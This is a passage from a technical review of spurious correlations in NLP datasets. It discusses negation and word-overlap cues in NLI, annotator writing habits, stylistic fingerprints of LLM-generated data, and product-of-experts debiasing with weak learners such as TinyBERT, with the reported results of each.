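If both are set to 0.5, then in a sample of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, "delicious" appears in 50 of each, and so does "isn't", so neither word predicts the label by itself. But changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the sentiment of every review. This dataset meets the competency standard perfectly, yet its labels depend entirely on two words that the z-test would not flag.

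With the more realistic values β₊ = 0.95 and β₋ = 0.80, "delicious" would appear in 95% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and "isn't" in 5% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. Both words now predict the label, even though nobody has behaved in a biased way. Removing the correlation for "delicious" requires β₊ = 1 − β₋, so if β₋ stays at 0.80, four out of five positive reviews would have to say that the food "isn't disappointing". A richer grammar adds more such conditions, and almost no natural dataset would meet them all. Eisenstein therefore thinks Gardner and colleagues put too much of the blame on annotators' biases.

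Of the four test words, only "pizza" has no effect on the label. Deleting "not" changes the label, as does replacing "amazing" with "greasy". "Cat" also affects the label, although it is the usual example of a meaningless cue. If the premise is about a dog running, "A dog is running" is entailed, while "A cat is running" may well be a contradiction. The accidental part of the word's correlation with the label comes from how often SNLI's workers chose a cat when they needed a false statement. The z-test measures both parts together.

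Eisenstein concludes that no statistic can identify the spurious correlations without knowledge of the task. That knowledge can be partial. For example, someone may know that the actors' names should not affect the sentiment of a film review without having a causal theory of English. But such knowledge doesn't explain why researchers worry more about "not" than about "delicious". The toy model treats the verb and the adjective alike, and Eisenstein says that singling out negation requires a further principle.

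One also has to know how the data were produced. Veitch and colleagues trace non-causal associations to confounding, where something else influences both the attribute and the label, and to selection, where the dataset includes only some cases. If a collection keeps only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will look better than it is. It also matters whether the label or the text came first. In SNLI, the label did, because workers were given a label and wrote text to fit it. In that case, an invariant model's predictions must be unrelated to the attribute among examples with the same label. If the text determines the label and the association comes from confounding, the predictions must instead be unrelated to the attribute across all examples. The two requirements generally conflict, and a model can meet the right one without being invariant,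 because invariance also depends on its predictions for texts that nobody wrote.

### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, put the difference between "pizza" and "not" into numbers. They borrowed two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* starts from examples that have the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits.
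- The *probability of sufficiency* starts from examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this makes nearly everything in language somewhat spurious, since context can override almost any word. It is more useful to distinguish low-sufficiency features by whether they are necessary for the label. A director's name in a review is unnecessary, so a model should ignore it. Negation, however, is often necessary. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and nobody could choose that label without seeing the "not".

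Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly sampled examples and then relabelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. The sample is too small to rank negation above word overlap, but large enough to separate both from punctuation. A competent reader therefore has to use negation and word overlap, the two best-known "spurious" cues in NLI.

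Cues like "not" are awkward to test because changing them should change the prediction. A tester can check whether a director's name misleads a model by changing the name and seeing whether the prediction changes. To test "not", the tester has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence until the label is different, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues showed how much these difficulties matter by measuring reliance on word overlap both on HANS and on a set of ordinary MNLI pairs in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise.

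| Model and test | Accuracy when entailed | Accuracy when not entailed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% | 86.3 |
| BERT-base, MNLI pairs | 96.4% | 82.5% | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI pairs | 97.1% | 93.6% | 3.5 |

They attribute the larger gaps on HANS to constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably". If they are right, HANS overstates the reliance on overlap. But the MNLI pairs may understate it if a second shortcut, based on negation, gives the right answer for many of the non-entailed pairs, as it does in the training data. Either way, when a larger model seems to stop using a shortcut on HANS, part of the improvement could come from learning how passives work.

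Necessity also affects what happens when researchers break a correlation. Joshi and colleagues grouped MNLI examples by whether they ended in "!!", a mark the experimenters had added, and balanced the labels within each group. RoBERTa-large did about equally well on both groups, whichever one it had trained on. When they grouped examples by word overlap instead, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. High- and low-overlap pairs require different skills. For example, knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week" does not help a model work out that northern Canada is cold. The researchers also erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing the punctuation did little damage, but erasing most of the overlap information sharply reduced accuracy on non-entailed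 pairs with high overlap.

### Correlations as sensible defaults

Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and argue that a model should learn many of these correlations. Text leaves most of its context unstated, so readers fill the gaps with what is usually true. In 2022, a good answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" was Joe Biden, but it would have been Donald Trump in a conversation about 2019 and Josiah Bartlet in one about the first season of *The West Wing*. Similarly, readers can usually assume that someone who receives a gift is happy about it. These "fallback" meanings are sometimes wrong, but a model couldn't learn them from a dataset balanced so that they predicted nothing.

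Gardner and colleagues can answer that they were describing a test of competence, and that a fair test could supply the missing context, so no default was needed. Keeping natural correlations in training data but removing them from test data would resolve much of the dispute, because Schwartz and Stanovsky object mainly to balancing training sets, and Gardner and colleagues say only that competent data are "presumably" needed for training as well. The remaining disagreement is over whether choosing a good default is part of understanding language. If it is, a test that removes every default cannot measure that ability.

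The argument is much stronger for some words than for others. Schwartz and Stanovsky's fallback meanings include "cat" as a sign of contradiction, which is useless outside SNLI. A model should also be less than certain when it relies on a default. They gave a RoBERTa-large model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for explaining predictions each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that this is a single example, and would prefer models to abstain or ask a question in such cases.

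### Sorting words into spurious and genuine

If telling harmful correlations from legitimate ones takes domain knowledge, people can supply it word by word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, asked whether a program could learn to extend their judgments. They used four datasets of short texts: film reviews, Kindle book reviews, Wikipedia comments and tweets, the last two labelled for toxicity. For each dataset they fitted a simple word-counting classifier and selected the 270 to 366 words with the most weight. Two annotators then marked some of these words as genuine or spurious, calling a word genuine if they would expect it, all else being equal, to help determine the label. The annotators agreed 96% of the time, and they judged 321 of 713 words, or 45%, to be spurious.

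The program looks for natural experiments. For each sentence containing a word, it takes the five words on either side and searches for the most similar context around a different word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matches "it's rare to see a movie that", and the labels differ, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin", and both are positive, so the name probably doesn't matter. The average difference in label over a word's N matches is

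τ_w = (1/N) × Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where s is a sentence with the word w, s* is its match, and each y is 1 or −1. Good matches are often missing, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier on τ_w together with measures of how close the matches were.

The program's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.82. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. When trained on one dataset and applied to another for the same task, the program scored between 0.70 and 0.74. It can help someone decide which words to check, but it would make many mistakes by itself. It also covers only words with a large weight in the first classifier. A word like "to", which leans slightly towards neutral, might never reach the annotators, and it is hard to say how they would have marked it.

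Some words can't be marked as simply harmful or legitimate. In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) studied the word "love" in film reviews, where it is associated with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label. The word can express praise or just describe the plot, as in a complaint about an awful actor and "the girl he loves". After using a neural network to adjust for the rest of the text, they estimated that the word itself raises the probability of a positive label by 2.9%. Because the true effect is unknown, they could check the method only on reviews they had altered by adding an irrelevant word, such as "artichoke", and changing some labels to give that word a known effect.

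### Correlation, use and harm

Different evidence is needed to show that a correlation exists in the data, that a model uses it, and that this use causes harm. In MNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, so the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. *UNMASK* points out that the odds ratio does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on "never". In the paper's control experiment on sentiment, the model exploited none of the correlations tested.

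To show that a model uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the feature and check how the prediction changes. If the feature is irrelevant, such as "pizza", any change in the prediction is a fault. If the feature is necessary, such as "not", only the part of the change that the new meaning doesn't justify is a fault, so someone has to relabel the edited text to identify it.

Whether a correlation is harmful depends on the texts the model is given. When Wang and Culotta removed suspected spurious words from their review classifiers, performance rose by up to 20% for films and 30% for Kindle books on sentences where those words were associated with the wrong label. It fell by about 20% on sentences where they were associated with the right label. Overall performance went down because there were more sentences of the second kind.

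A correlation can also be real, stable and harmful. For example, Bell and Wang note that comments mentioning minority groups are more often toxic because those groups are targets of abuse. A filter that relies on this correlation will block harmless comments containing the word "gay". Schwartz and Stanovsky, who otherwise defend defaults, make an exception for social biases of this kind. By contrast, blond hair is correlated with being a woman in a popular dataset of celebrity photos. Researchers call this correlation spurious because it involves gender, but Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm.

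The substitution claim is about which correlations a model uses, so the many words in SNLI that correlate with a label are only candidates for substitution. A large model could treat "for" as weak evidence of the neutral label and almost never make a mistake as a result, because it would have better evidence on most pairs. Its accuracy would look the same as that of a model that ignored the word.

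## Annotator identity and writing habits as hidden cues

The cues discussed so far were mostly single words, which researchers can list and count. The identity of an example's writer can also help predict its label, even if the text never names the writer. Suppose two people each write equal numbers of true and false statements. One uses "really" only in true statements, and the other uses it just as often but only in false ones. Across the dataset, the word appears equally often with each label, so the z-test shows no association between them. But a model that can tell the two writers apart, perhaps by sentence length or punctuation, can correctly label every statement containing "really".

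The usual way of testing a model hides its reliance on annotators' writing habits. Researchers shuffle all the examples and set some aside for testing, so someone who wrote 1,000 examples might have 900 in the training data and 100 in the test data. The habits the model learned from the 900 still help it label the 100. An annotator-disjoint split avoids this by putting all of a person's examples in either the training data or the test data.

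### Recognizing individual writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this effect in three datasets with records of who wrote each example: MNLI, OpenBookQA (multiple-choice questions based on science facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday concepts). They fine-tuned BERT-base on each dataset twice, once as usual and once with a code for the writer added to every input.

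| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the top five | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The code raised accuracy on all three, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). In MNLI, workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the code alone is almost useless for predicting the label. It presumably helps the model interpret the rest of the text in light of that worker's habits.

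Models don't normally receive a code identifying an example's writer, so Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to predict which of the five most prolific writers, if any, had produced an example. F1 scores for these writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. The model scored 0.8 for the top writer in OpenBookQA, who had produced 24% of the dataset, but stayed below 0.5 for every top writer in MNLI.

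They then tested BERT on examples by writers who were absent from the training data, either one prolific writer or a group of five less prolific ones. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | One prolific writer held out | Five minor writers held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
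| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Only OpenBookQA shows a consistent drop in accuracy, and only for the minor writers. Accuracy fell by more than 12 points for all five groups, though each test set had only about 45 to 130 questions. The other results are hard to interpret because some people write harder questions than others.

To test whether a held-out writer's examples were hard or just unlike the training data, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the examples were just hard, this should have made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI. They concluded that annotator bias was evident in the two question-answering datasets, and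 that differences between writers in MNLI mostly reflected difficulty.

The experiment doesn't show what the model learned about each writer, which could have been phrasing, a favourite topic or a fact used in several questions. The MNLI result is less reassuring than it looks, because the code's benefit there was statistically very clear (p = 0.0000005). Individual habits therefore do carry some information about the labels, and BERT-base may have been poor at recognizing the writers. Geva and colleagues didn't test a larger model.

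The size of the effect varies elsewhere too. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.3% on posts by unseen authors, only about 0.7 points lower than with a random split. The choice of annotators may also matter. *Cascading Biases* (2022) ranked annotators by how much they seemed to rely on mental shortcuts, such as basing a question on the first or last sentence of a passage. For almost every shortcut measured, models trained on examples from the third who seemed to rely on it most generalized worse to other people's examples than models trained on examples from a random set of annotators.

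Geva and colleagues recommended annotator-disjoint test sets, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019) adopted the idea by reserving some "exclusive" workers for the test set.

### Why more writers are only a partial remedy

Another remedy is to hire more annotators. In Gardner and colleagues' model of biased writing, this helps only with habits that are unrelated across annotators, which cancel out. Habits that annotators share, because they come from the same culture or have read the same instructions, remain no matter how many are hired.

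A simplified version of the argument shows how much cancellation to expect. Suppose that writer j associates a word with a label to the extent m + d_j, where m is a habit everyone shares and d_j is the writer's own deviation from it. If writer j produces a share w_j of the examples that contain the word, the association in the whole dataset is

m + Σ w_j d_j

If the deviations are independent and have a typical size s, the second term is typically about s × √(Σ w_j²), or s / √k with k equally productive writers. If personal deviations were typically 10 points, the second term would be about 1 point with 100 writers and 0.1 with 10,000, but m would stay the same.

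Writers' habits average out less well when some writers produce many more examples than others. If w_j is writer j's overall share of the examples, 1 / Σ w_j² gives the number of equally productive writers whose habits would average out equally well. By this measure, Geva and colleagues' data show that OpenBookQA's 84 writers were equivalent to at most 12 equally productive ones, CommonsenseQA's 132 to at most 10, and MNLI's 380 to at most 67. This fits Geva and colleagues' suggestion that MNLI was less affected because it was larger and its examples were less concentrated among a few writers.

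Even perfect cancellation wouldn't remove every personal cue. In the example of "really", the two habits cancel exactly, but a model that recognizes the writers can still use both. Limiting how much each person writes would help, because the model would have fewer examples of each person's habits to learn from.

### Habits that come from the task

In the story cloze task, a dataset of short stories, a program reads four sentences and chooses between a sensible ending and an incoherent one. The designers had the same person write both endings so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed that the endings still revealed it, through habits the writers shared.

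A simple linear classifier trained on the endings alone, using sentence length, short word sequences and four-character sequences, labelled 64.5% of individual endings correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Given both endings of a pair but not the story, it picked the correct one in 72.4% of cases, only 2.3 points below the best system at the time.

No single cue explains this. Incoherent endings averaged 8.47 words and sensible ones 8.75, a difference too small to be much use by itself. Incoherent endings also had fewer pronouns, fewer exclamation marks and more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues note that liars' writing shows some of the same tendencies, and argue that being asked for a bad ending changes how people write. Some of the difference may come from content rather than style, since an ending that doesn't fit a cheerful story is likely to be gloomy. Either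 way, an annotator-disjoint split would probably miss the problem, because new writers given the same task would tend to write similarly.

Instructions can also give writers a shared habit. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, and looked for the most common wording in the sample questions shown to workers. On average, 73% of the samples in a dataset shared one pattern, and about 60% of the questions workers then wrote also had it. In Quoref, a dataset about what names and pronouns refer to, 36% of the samples asked for a name with wording such as "What is the name", but nearly 60% of the final questions did. When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any samples, the patterns were much less common. This is good evidence that the samples caused the patterns, and it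 makes Gururangan and colleagues' suspicion about the dogs in SNLI's instructions more plausible.

These patterns differ from the cues in SNLI because a question that begins "How long" doesn't reveal its answer. But they can inflate scores by narrowing the range of skills a model needs. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5 only on questions with the pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the average F1 gap was 8.6 points for the smaller model (220 million parameters) and 4.4 for the larger (770 million). Training on all the data reduced the gaps to 5.2 and about 1.5. The larger model therefore depended less on these patterns, as the substitution claim predicts for obvious cues. But the researchers found the patterns by reading samples, so the experiment covers only patterns that people can easily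 see.

### Looking for shared ideas

Writers may also share ideas that they express in different words. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, tried to find these by grouping similar sentences and checking whether any group had an unusual mix of labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on premise-hypothesis pairs as usual.
2. Give it only the sentences that annotators wrote, and record its internal representation of each, taken just before the final classification step.
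3. Compress the representations to 30 dimensions and sort them into 50 clusters.
4. For each cluster, calculate how far its label shares are from those of the whole dataset.
5. Count the clusters above a threshold, and combine the counts for all thresholds into a single score.

For cluster i, the distance in step 4 is

s_i = (1/3) × Σ_j ( P(label j) − P(label j | cluster i) )²

A cluster with a single label would score 0.22 if the three labels were equally common overall. But Saxon and colleagues call a cluster biased when it scores above 0.25, so they may have used a different scale, and the scores are best used to compare datasets. SNLI scored 14.0, MNLI about 7, and a dataset of hand-edited examples about 5.5. About a third of SNLI's validation examples were in biased clusters. These included examples that were hard for the model to learn as well as easy ones, so discarding the easy examples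 would not remove the bias.

The clusters may not correspond to topics. The model has already learned to predict labels, so it may group two sentences only because it classifies both as contradictions. Translation provides better evidence of shared ideas. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual model on English MNLI hypotheses alone and tested it on hypotheses that people had translated into 14 other languages. It scored 55.0%, which is 21.7 points above guessing. A hypothesis-only model scores about 24 points above guessing on English MNLI, so most of the leakage doesn't depend on English wording. But translation preserves negation and words for sleeping, so the model could still be relying on the meanings of individual words rather than on broader ideas.

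### When a language model is the writer

If one language model writes a whole dataset, no other writer's habits can offset its own. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* tested this by giving SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, each of which wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT classifiers given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

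GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and "swimming" appears in about a third of its contradictions. As with "There" in entailed hypotheses, it also strengthened cues that were weak in human writing. Its neutral hypotheses contain 89% of its uses of "for" and 85% of its uses of "to". A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on SNLI's own. The prompt influenced the models too. "Someone" and "catch", which appeared in its sample neutral hypothesis, became strong cues for that label in Llama's data.

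The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They were given one premise at a time, so they could not follow SNLI's advice to avoid reusing sentences, and the study used a single prompt. But more careful prompting may not fully solve the problem. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, repeatedly refined their prompts to have GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests. Researchers generally judged that its edits followed the guidelines better than human ones, but the model-written versions were easier for language models to solve. The reason could be giveaway cues or just simpler edits.

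Models also differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to identify which of five chatbots from 2024 had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% after they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, which suggests that much of the difference is in word choice. But accuracy was above 91% after another model had paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese, so some of the difference doesn't depend on the original wording.

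In the same study, Sun and colleagues' BERT-based classifier identified the chatbot 91.1% of the time. For models without chat training, whose styles are harder to tell apart, it scored 66.0%, while the most advanced version of the classifier scored 87.3%. This suggests that better language models can detect fainter signs of authorship, at least when trained to look for them. The results don't show whether these models use those signs when trained for another task.

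A model trained on another model's text picks up recognizable traits of that model's writing. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that even models trained on the same data write detectably differently when only the order of the data or the initial weights differ.

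When different writers produce the right and wrong answers in a dataset, a model can use writing style to predict the label. MedHallu, a test of whether models can spot false medical claims, pairs the conclusion of a published study with a wrong answer written by a language model. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, negation and hedging. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 on MedHallu, compared with 0.59 on SNLI. Length alone gave 0.71, so shortening the longer answers would not be enough to fix the test. The score doesn't show how much of the stylistic difference between right and wrong answers comes from authorship and how much from the wrong answers being false. To separate the two, the dataset would also need correct answers written by the model.

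## Weak and shallow models as detectors of unlabelled biases

Most of the methods described so far require someone to choose what to examine, such as single words, the hypothesis without its premise or the identity of the writer. Another approach, which does not require anyone to name a shortcut first, is to train a deliberately limited model, or weak learner, on the same dataset and use its mistakes. This assumes that accidental correlations are usually easier to learn than the task, so a weak learner will pick up little else. The examples it labels correctly with confidence are then mostly ones that a shortcut can solve, and its confident errors are mostly exceptions to a shortcut.

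Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, argue from known cases that dataset biases tend to be simple. Most of the biases researchers had already found led models to very simple rules, while a good model of a language task should need at least some complexity. Clark et al. concede that there is "no guarantee" that every bias is simple. The known biases may also be unrepresentative, since simple ones are the easiest for people to notice.

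### Limiting a model's size or its data

Sanh and colleagues limited the size of their weak learner. They used TinyBERT, a two-layer version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, and their main model was the much larger BERT-base. They fine-tuned both on all of MNLI, where TinyBERT scored 67%, well below BERT-base.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, limited the data instead, training a full-size BERT-base on only 2,000 of MNLI's 392,000 training pairs. An experiment with a planted cue had suggested that this would work. They put a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs, and in 60% to 90% of those the digit matched the label. BERT learned to use the digit well before it learned much about inference. Early in training, it labelled nearly all test pairs correctly when the digit matched the label and almost none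 when it didn't.

The next step needs a confident weak learner, but stopping the training early produced a model that gave most of its answers a probability of only about 0.4. Utama and colleagues therefore made three passes over the same 2,000 pairs. They chose these settings so that the model would be right on 60% to 70% of the training pairs it had not seen and would give more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9.

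A third option is to limit what the model can represent. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, used a component that ignores word order and trained the main model to rely on information that this component lacks. They considered it impractical to correct biased words one at a time because there are so many. For example, models tend to answer "neutral" when they see "also".

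### Training a main model against the weak one

Both Sanh and Utama's groups used the weak learner to train a better main model through a product of experts. The method works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives each label before converting them to probabilities:

1. Fine-tune the weak learner as usual, then freeze it.
2. For each training example, add the two models' logits for every label j, so that e_j = w_j + m_j, where w is the weak learner's logit and m the main model's.
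3. Convert the sums to probabilities, compute the loss and update only the main model.
4. Discard the weak learner and use the main model alone.

Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which explains the name. With two possible answers, each model needs only one logit. If the correct answer is the positive one, the loss is

L = −(m + w) + log(1 + exp(m + w))

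and its gradient with respect to the main model's logit is

dL/dm = σ(m + w) − 1

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts a logit to a probability. The push on the main model is therefore one minus the probability that the two models jointly give to the correct answer.

One of the MNLI pairs that TinyBERT got wrong has a premise about Jon, who "stood in silence and observed the scout", and the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything." The premise entails the hypothesis, but TinyBERT chose contradiction, presumably because of "didn't". We treat the choice as entailed or not entailed and assume that the weak learner gives the correct answer a logit of −4, or a probability of 2%. The table compares this case with two others.

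| Weak learner | w | Push if the main model is undecided (m = 0) | Push if the main model is 95% sure of the correct answer (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely right (98%) | 4 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Unsure (50%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Surely wrong (2%) | −4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

When the weak learner is unsure, the main model trains as it would without the weak learner. When the weak learner is confident and right, the main model learns almost nothing from the example. When the weak learner is confident and wrong, as with Jon, even a main model that already has the right answer gets a training signal about fifteen times as strong as in ordinary training. He, Zha and Wang (2019) had derived the same behaviour for any number of labels in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. In their version, researchers chose the biased model to match a cue they already knew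 about, for example by training it on hypotheses alone.

The same arithmetic explains a drawback of the method. If w is 4, the main model can have a logit of −1 and the joint probability of the correct answer will still be 95%. But the main model is used alone at test time, when it would give the correct answer a probability of only 27%. It can therefore learn to counteract everything the weak learner has picked up, including things that are true. To limit this, Sanh and colleagues also tried adding the main model's ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3. Utama and colleagues gradually flattened the weak learner's predictions during training, so that it had less influence towards the end. In a paraphrase task, flattening them completely returned the main model to its original performance on a challenge set, so models can evidently still pick up a shortcut late in training.

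### What TinyBERT got wrong

Sanh and colleagues hand-sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had labelled incorrectly with high confidence. It had labelled 46% of them "contradiction" and 51% "entailment". In 43% of the 1,000, it had answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. In one of these pairs, New Kingston "boasts few attractions for visitors" in the first sentence and has many attractions for tourists in the second.

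TinyBERT thus appears to have found the two best-known cues in MNLI on its own. The evidence would be stronger if the study also reported what share of other MNLI pairs have the same features. Long sentences can easily share five words, so many pairs that TinyBERT labelled correctly may do so too.

The remaining 14% fit neither pattern. They consist of 8% with a wrong "entailment" and fewer than five shared words, 3% with a wrong "contradiction" and no listed negation, and 3% with a wrong "neutral". Some of these errors could come from unknown biases, but others may come from examples that are mislabelled or hard. Sanh and colleagues compared their weak model's confident errors with a map of MNLI based on how models learn each example, and found them in a region where mislabelled examples are common.

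They did notice one possible new bias, in which words with a negative tone, such as "dull" and "boring", often seemed to lead TinyBERT to answer "contradiction". They left this for future work, so it is unclear how strong the pattern is or whether it also appears in BERT-base.

### Gains on one test and not on another

The next table gives results for MNLI, HANS (the word-overlap test) and the "hard" part of MNLI's test set, which contains only pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The figures are averages over six training runs.

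| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| BERT-base, combined loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

Product of experts more than doubled accuracy on the pairs where the overlap rule fails, but lowered it by 17 points on the pairs where the rule works. Averaged over both halves of HANS, accuracy rose from about 62% to 69%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model being more likely to answer "not entailed" on any pair.

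Product of experts alone gave no improvement on the hard set. The combined loss gained 0.7 points, but on a second hard set, drawn from MNLI's mismatched genres, it scored 76.4%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training. These results matter for subtle biases because the hard set covers far more cues than HANS does. The method clearly reduced reliance on word overlap, but there is little sign that it reduced reliance on the many smaller cues in the hypotheses.

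Utama and colleagues had similar results with their data-limited weak learner. Product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%. A version built specifically to counter word overlap reached 67.9% on HANS. They also tried a different training method, which makes the main model less confident on examples the weak learner finds easy, and tested the resulting models on four other inference datasets. Targeting overlap alone lowered accuracy by about half a point on two of the datasets, while using the general weak learner raised it on all four, by 0.4 to 3 points. These gains are small, but they suggest that the weak learner had captured more than overlap.

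To test the method on a cue they controlled, Sanh and colleagues took 20,000 MNLI training pairs and put a digit standing for one of the three labels before each hypothesis. As the share of correct digits in training rose to 90%, TinyBERT's accuracy on the test pairs fell to 0%. The paper describes the test digits as random, but a model that followed random digits would still be right a third of the time, so the digits were probably always wrong. Once at least 60% of the training digits were correct, the main model trained with product of experts was more accurate than one with ordinary training, but it also failed as the share approached 100%. The main model depends on training pairs with a wrong digit, and their number falls from 2,000 when 90% of the digits are correct to 200 at 99%.

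### How weak the weak learner has to be

A stronger weak learner makes the method push the main model further from the weak learner's predictions. Sanh and colleagues tried weak learners of up to 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model reached 97% accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, but only 3% on those where it works and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The main model had apparently learned to avoid the weak learner's answers, even though they were usually right.

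Clark and colleagues had the same trouble when they froze a fairly strong weak learner before training the main model. Performance was always poor and sometimes close to chance. Their alternative, the mixed-capacity ensemble, trains a small and a large model together. The total loss is

L(both models) + 0.2 × L(small model)

where each L is the usual classification loss. The second term rewards the small model for making good predictions by itself, so simple patterns tend to end up there, while the large model takes on the patterns that the small one cannot represent.

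They also push the two models to use different information. Suppose a word makes contradiction twice as likely as the alternative. If both models use the word, their combined prediction makes contradiction four times as likely, and this overconfidence raises the loss. To make this penalty work, they keep refitting each model's final layer so that its own probabilities are as accurate as possible. Training then tends to remove the duplicate information from one model.

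Training BERT-base alongside a small model that largely ignores word order raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 77.6% on a hard set made from MNLI and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by only one point. Using a hypothesis-only model as the biased model instead raised accuracy on the hard set to 79.8%, about twice the gain. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using examples from the challenge tests, which someone facing an unknown bias would not have. When they used the same architecture for both models, the results were often worse than with no correction.

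### Cues that a weak learner misses

All of these experiments checked for known biases. TinyBERT's errors were recognisable because negation and overlap were already known biases, and HANS could measure the improvement because McCoy and colleagues had already identified the overlap rule. Rediscovering known cues is a useful check on the method, but it gives no estimate of how many unknown cues a weak learner would catch.

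A weak learner also flags examples without identifying the cue behind them. It assigns the Jon pair a high loss, but someone still has to read the pair and guess that "didn't" is responsible. This is easy when the cue is a negation but hard when it is a combination of slight preferences in wording. The examples a weak learner gets right are not clear evidence of bias either, because it picks up some of the real task. He et al. trained a model without word-order information and got 66.1% on MNLI, but they do not attribute all of this to bias, since the words in a sentence narrow down what it can mean.

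Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models, which scored 79% to 85% on MNLI pairs that a simple overlap model had labelled correctly and 56% to 59% on pairs it had labelled incorrectly. When a hypothesis-only model was used to sort the pairs instead, the scores were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. The gaps confirm that the shallow models used both word overlap and hypothesis-only cues. But a model that used only these cues would do worse than guessing on the incorrectly labelled pairs, and the shallow models scored well above the one-third expected from guessing. They had therefore learned something more, which could be other cues, real inference or both.

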